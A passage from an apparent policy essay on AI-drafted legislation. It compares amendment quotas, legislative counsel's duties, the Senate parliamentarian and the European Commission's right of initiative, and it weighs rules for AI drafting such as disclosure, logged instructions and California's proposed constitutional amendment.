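An unlimited right to offer AI-written amendments would probably not last. The table shows how much floor time 214 minority members could demand if each amendment got ten minutes of debate.

| Limit | Most amendments to one bill | Floor time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per member | 10,700 | 1,783 hours |
| 5 per member | 1,070 | 178 hours |
| 1 per member | 214 | 36 hours |
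| 20 for the whole party | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Any majority faced with 10,700 amendments would adopt a closed rule, and much of the public might sympathize. Reforms in the 1970s brought many more members into House floor debate, and defenders of restrictive rules argue that the resulting disorder, along with amendments meant only to delay, made those rules necessary.

Majorities also close debate for reasons other than the number of amendments. In 2025 the Rules Committee blocked a larger share of amendments even though submissions had slowed. Its chair, Virginia Foxx, said the party's narrow margin was the reason to be careful about which amendments come to a vote. A limit on the number of amendments would not remove that motive, but leaders would find it harder to blame restrictions on the minority's behavior.

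A party quota seems better than a limit per member, as long as the minority chooses which amendments to use it on. If the quota were 20 and the Rules Committee chose, it could pick the 20 weakest. With only 20 votes available, the minority would gain nothing by writing thousands of amendments and would have a reason to use AI to find the best ones. Small factions would lose out unless the party had to reserve part of the quota for them, perhaps for any amendment with 20 sponsors.

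Setting the number in advance would also answer the Italian senators' complaint about the chair's discretion. But a House majority could waive the quota for a single bill through a special rule, or repeal it as easily as it removed the instructions from the motion to recommit in 2021. Colorado's voters protected their guarantee of a committee vote from that kind of change by putting it in the state constitution.

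## Duties and limits on those who write the text

Amendment rights let members correct a bill after it is written. Legislatures can also impose duties on the writer, as they already do with their own lawyers.

### What the law asks of legislative counsel

The US House drafting office works under a 1970 statute, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2022 Edition* (2022). Its lawyers must help members achieve a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression" of their policies. They must be impartial on policy and may not argue for or against a bill, unless the Speaker or a committee asks about a proposal that affects the office itself. An attorney-client relationship protects their communications with members.

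Any member can ask for a draft, but the head of the office may, with the Speaker's approval, limit how much of the office's time one member uses. The Speaker appoints the head "without regard to political affiliation" but can dismiss the head at any time. The statute sets no penalty for breaking any of these duties. The Senate has a separate drafting office, which dates from a 1919 law, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2016).

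| Counsel's duty | Can a commercial AI system meet it? | Who would answer for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Partly, and staff can test it | The vendor, or whoever wrote the instructions |
| Confidentiality | Partly, through a contract | The vendor |
| Service to every member | Yes, if all offices get the same access and the same help | The administrators who bought it |
| Appointment on fitness alone | Yes, if the chamber tests products before buying | The same administrators |
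| Faithful expression of a member's policy | Not reliably | In practice, the member who introduces the bill |

Impartiality is easier to measure in an AI system than in a lawyer. A chamber could send the system thousands of matched requests from opposite sides, as Phan and colleagues did, and write a minimum score into the vendor's contract. Nobody has tested legislative counsel this way, so we don't know what score would match them. The chamber would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model.

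Confidentiality is harder to reproduce. A contract can forbid the vendor to read or keep an aide's requests, but it doesn't place the system under a lawyer's professional duties. A lawyer who leaks a draft can lose her license as well as her job, while a vendor whose employee leaks one might only pay damages or lose a customer.

The Speaker can dismiss the head of the drafting office, which could threaten the office's neutrality, but both parties would notice a dismissal. An administrator, however, could change an AI drafter's standing instructions in a minute without anyone outside the office knowing. A chamber that wants similar protection would need to require notice to both parties before any such change takes effect.

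Responsibility is also less clear when an AI system drafts a bill and something goes wrong. Suppose a data-breach bill exempts companies that encrypt their data, and nobody remembers asking for the exemption. If counsel wrote the bill, the sponsor can ask the lawyer why the exemption is there. If an AI system wrote it, the vendor can blame the aide's request, the aide can blame the model, and the administrators can point out they only approved the product. Making one official answerable for the system's text would prevent this, but that official would need enough staff to check the text.

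### The Senate parliamentarian

The Senate parliamentarian is a nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules. Her advice on the Byrd Rule, which limits what certain budget bills can contain, often helps the minority block provisions, though she has no gatekeeping right.

The presiding senator may accept or reject the parliamentarian's advice, and other senators can appeal the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of the Parliamentarian in the House and Senate* (2018). A simple majority can decide most appeals, but overturning a Byrd Rule decision takes 60 votes. That threshold protects the minority only as long as the presiding senator follows the advice. If the presiding senator rejected advice to strike a provision, the provision's opponents would need 60 votes to remove it.

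In May 2025, Senate Republicans bypassed the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, to cancel federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the national ones. The Congressional Review Act allows Congress to overturn agency rules without meeting the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. But Roll Call's *In CRA first, Senate blocks an EPA waiver after procedural change* (2025) reports that MacDonough and Congress's auditing agency had both found that the waivers were not rules.

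Majority Leader John Thune created a new precedent during a separate vote under the same act and then used it for the waivers, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections* describes. The Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the main waiver. Republican Lisa Murkowski said the procedure was meant to ensure that senators were "not overruling the parliamentarian", according to NOTUS's *Senate Overturns California's Electric Vehicle Mandate in Defiance of Parliamentarian*. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2025), an opponent acknowledged that 51 votes were enough to overrule the parliamentarian.

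Michigan Public (2025) called it an overruling anyway, and reported that the Senate had done this only a handful of times in the role's 90-year history. Republicans' efforts to avoid the label suggest that defying the parliamentarian is still politically damaging. The majority will accept that damage if it values the policy enough, as with the burden of forcing a bill out of committee in the earlier model.

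In 2026, MacDonough advised that $1 billion for the Secret Service, connected to a proposed White House ballroom, would violate the Byrd Rule. President Trump called for Thune to fire her and also complained about similar advice on a voter-identification proposal, according to Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026). Thune defended her as a fair referee whose advice helps and hurts both parties. *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian* (Penley, 2026) reports that he also said Republicans lacked the votes to pass the voter-identification bill, the SAVE America Act. If he was right, replacing her would not have been enough to pass it.

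Majority leaders have replaced Senate parliamentarians. A new Democratic majority dismissed Robert Dove in 1987, and he returned in 1995, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate Parliamentarian*. Republicans dismissed him in 2001 after he advised that they could pass only one tax-cutting bill that year through the budget process. Gould, who interviewed nearly two dozen parliamentarians and congressional staff for *Law Within Congress* (2020), notes that Republicans said Dove's inconsistency made it hard for them to plan, although his unwelcome advice probably contributed to his dismissal. Democrats were angry with Dove too, because he had allowed tax cuts through the budget process at all.

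A threat to dismiss the parliamentarian can influence their advice even if it is never carried out. A Senate staffer told Gould that majority leaders had several times threatened to replace the parliamentarian and backed down only after receiving advice they liked. This is one person's account, but it means the office may be less independent than the small number of overrulings suggests.

Gould argues that parliamentarians protect themselves by following precedent very strictly and explaining as little as possible. In the 1990s, the House parliamentarian applied a 1908 precedent on spending bills even though some in the office thought the precedent was poorly reasoned. A parliamentarian who follows precedent even when it seems wrong is harder to accuse of favoring a party.

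An AI system might apply precedents as consistently as a parliamentarian does. But parliamentarians also rely on reputations built over long careers. Every new one has already worked in the office as a deputy or assistant, so both parties have had years to see how that person treats them. A chamber that switches to a new model every year would have to build that trust again each time.

A legislature could still borrow the advisory role for AI-written bills. Counsel might flag a definition that undercuts a bill's stated purpose, such as the narrower meaning of "customer" in the data-breach bill. The chamber would then have to vote on whether to keep the definition. A simple majority should be enough to keep it, because a 60 percent requirement would let a minority use counsel's mistakes to protect the status quo.

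### The European Commission's control of proposals

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has more formal control over first drafts than anyone in Congress. Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can pass most laws only on a proposal from the Commission. In some areas, such as police cooperation, a quarter of the member states can make a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, can amend or reject most proposals, but they have no equivalent of a discharge petition. The Commission is therefore a harder case for the finding by Crombez and colleagues that absolute gatekeeping rights are rare.

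The Commission can block a new law by not proposing it, and it writes the text of the laws it does propose. It can also, to some extent, make take-it-or-leave-it offers, because for most of the procedure the Council needs every government's agreement to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes, but usually needs only a large majority of governments to accept it.

Suppose the status quo is 40, the Commission proposes 58, and most governments want 50. They would rather change the proposal to 50, but that requires unanimity, so a single government that wants 60 can stop them. They would then accept 58 because they prefer it to 40. The Commission's advantage is smaller in practice than this example implies, because it often changes its text to get a deal and because the unanimity requirement no longer applies once Parliament and the Council reach formal conciliation talks.

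Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament, by a majority of all its members, to request a proposal from the Commission. If the Commission refuses, it must give reasons. In 2019, shortly before becoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to respond to such requests with legislation, subject to the EU's usual tests of whether a law is needed.

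The results have varied:

- In March 2021 Parliament requested a law making companies check their supply chains for human rights and environmental harms. The Commission proposed one in 2022, and it passed in 2024.
- In January 2021 Parliament requested a law giving employees a right to ignore work messages outside working hours. Four years later the Commission had not proposed one.
- In October 2020 Parliament requested rules on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission proposed a narrower law in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

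The Commission can keep control even after it agrees to a request. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal before Parliament and the Council have acted, but it must be able to justify doing so.

Citizens can also ask the Commission to propose a law through a European citizens' initiative, which needs a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven member states. The Commission must then answer, but it can decline to propose anything. It declined in 2014 when an initiative called One of Us sought to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos. The organizers sued, and in 2019 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's freedom to refuse.

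By the end of 2023, the Commission had answered ten initiatives since the procedure began in 2012. Right2Water, the first to qualify, contributed to a revised drinking-water law, but the law came seven years after the organizers submitted their signatures and did less than they wanted. After the End the Cage Age initiative, the Commission promised to propose a ban on caged farming by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline.

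These devices limit the Commission's blocking power by making it explain a refusal. They do little to limit its control over wording, because it still writes the text when it agrees to a request. If a legislature required every bill to start from an AI draft, a right to request a draft would need to go further. When the system refused, its operator would have to give a reason within a few days, and human counsel would then write the bill.

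The Commission's impact assessments are a more useful precedent for dealing with options that drafters leave out. For major proposals, Commission staff are expected to compare several policy options, including no change, and an internal board reviews the analysis. Staff can choose weak alternatives to favor one option, but outsiders can see the list and challenge it. A similar list for the data-breach bill might include letting customers sue, and if it didn't, a consumer group could ask why.

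### Rules for drafting with AI

Most rules for AI drafting concern wording. They don't stop a chair from ignoring a bill, or leaders from bringing a fully disclosed AI draft to the floor under a closed rule.

| Rule | Power it limits | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Wording, indirectly | Deciding what counts as use | Weak, since warnings did little in writing experiments |
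| Human review | Wording | Expert time | Lawyers catch errors, but omissions are harder to see |
| Logged instructions | The operator's influence on wording | Risk to confidentiality | Indirect, from experiments with hidden instructions |
| Comparison with existing law | Changes hidden in technical wording | Building and checking the tool | Long use by hand, but little on whether it changes bills |
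| Drafts from competing systems | Wording, including omissions | More text to read | Weak if the systems are similar |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines | None directly | Staff time | Too general to test as a single rule |
| California's proposed amendment | Wording | Lawsuits over valid laws | None yet |

Some legislators already disclose their use of AI. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) gives examples from Arizona, New York and Congress, including an Arizona representative who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. These legislators volunteered the information, so their cases are weak evidence of how a mandatory rule would affect people who prefer not to disclose.

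A mandatory rule would also have to define AI use. The Committee on House Administration, which oversees House technology, found that vendors were adding AI to software that House staff already used, so an aide could use AI without opening a chatbot. If a suggested phrase in a word processor counted, nearly every bill might carry the same label, and members would learn to ignore it.

The committee also required House offices to make their AI uses public. Almost no such information had been available in mid-2023. The committee's published summary describes one set of uses only as "Varied Member, Committee, and Leadership Use Cases," which is too vague to help a member judge a particular bill. A better rule would require sponsors to say who supplied the first text and what standing instructions any AI drafter was following. It would also cover drafts from lobbyists, whether or not the lobbyists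 used AI.

The quality of human review depends on the time and attention reviewers give it. The volunteers in the study by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited the AI's text, and an aide who has only to approve a draft may be no more careful. Reviewers would probably do better if they had to answer counsel's usual questions in writing, such as who the bill covers and who enforces it, and name the main alternatives the sponsor rejected.

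Reviewing each of the 10,564 House bills introduced in 2023–2024 for two hours would have taken 21,128 hours, the full-time work of about six lawyers for both years. That seems feasible for an office with 78 lawyers, though the longest bills would need far more than two hours, and the estimate leaves out amendments. The "formatting only" track, by contrast, lets clients skip legal review.

Logs would let reviewers see instructions that don't appear in the text, such as one telling a legislature's drafting system to avoid lawsuits. To test whether that instruction led the system to remove the customers' right to sue, investigators would also need the same version of the model, which a vendor may have retired.

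Publishing full logs would expose members' plans, and aides might switch to private accounts to avoid this. A chamber could instead publish the system's standing instructions, which apply to everyone, and seal individual requests. A nonpartisan officer could open a sealed request if either the member who made it or the leaders of both parties agreed.

Side-by-side comparison is the oldest of these checks. Since 1929, the House's Ramseyer rule has required committee reports to show how a bill would change existing law. The House's Comparative Print Suite automates such comparisons, so staff can rerun them when leaders replace the base text. The Committee on House Administration lists the suite among the House's AI uses but gives no figures on its accuracy or how often it leads anyone to change a bill.

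For the data-breach bill, the comparison would show the changed definition of "customer", but an aide would still have to work out how the change affects the company's total fine. The comparison wouldn't show that the bill lacks a right to sue, because existing law has no such right either and the tool shows only what a bill changes.

Drafts from competing systems are better suited to finding omissions, but only if the systems differ. To make that more likely, a chamber could have the second system search other states' laws for ways of handling data breaches that the first draft left out, instead of writing another bill. An aide could read a one-page list of these much faster than a second full draft.

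The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, published voluntary guidelines for parliaments' use of AI in 2024. The guidelines recommend human oversight, risk management and training, but each parliament has to decide how to apply them to a particular bill. The US House's more concrete policy sorts AI uses by risk, allows some, prohibits others, and requires a full review at least once a year. However, staff often don't know the rules.

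### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. It would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval. Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI for research, comparisons and summaries, and the proposal would not ban AI drafting outright. But it would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human judgment in creating it.

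She did not explain who would decide this or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule must be precise about what it forbids and for whom. Suppose an aide asks an AI for a data-breach bill, reads the draft once and changes nothing, and the legislature passes it after two hearings. A human requested the bill and humans voted for it, but the model may have written its definition of "customer" and left out the right to sue.

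A company facing a large fine under that law would have a strong reason to argue that AI made those choices. To settle the question, a court might want to see the aide's requests and notes, which legislatures usually try to keep confidential. Sponsors would then have a reason not to keep logs, so the amendment could undermine one of the more promising checks on AI drafting.

The amendment also targets AI, although the problem it addresses is older. A legislator who copied a lobbyist's bill without reading it would apparently be safe if a human had written it, while one who used AI to draft a bill and then spent a week revising it might have to defend the result in court.

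If a court struck down the data-breach law, the old $30 fine would return. The amendment would therefore give a law's opponents, if they could afford to sue, a new way to restore the status quo after losing the vote. Legislators could avoid this by enforcing the rule themselves before final passage. Any member could ask the sponsor to explain a clause, and if the sponsor couldn't, the chamber would have to vote separately on whether to keep it. That would take some floor time, but no law would be at risk years later because of how an aide had used a chatbot.
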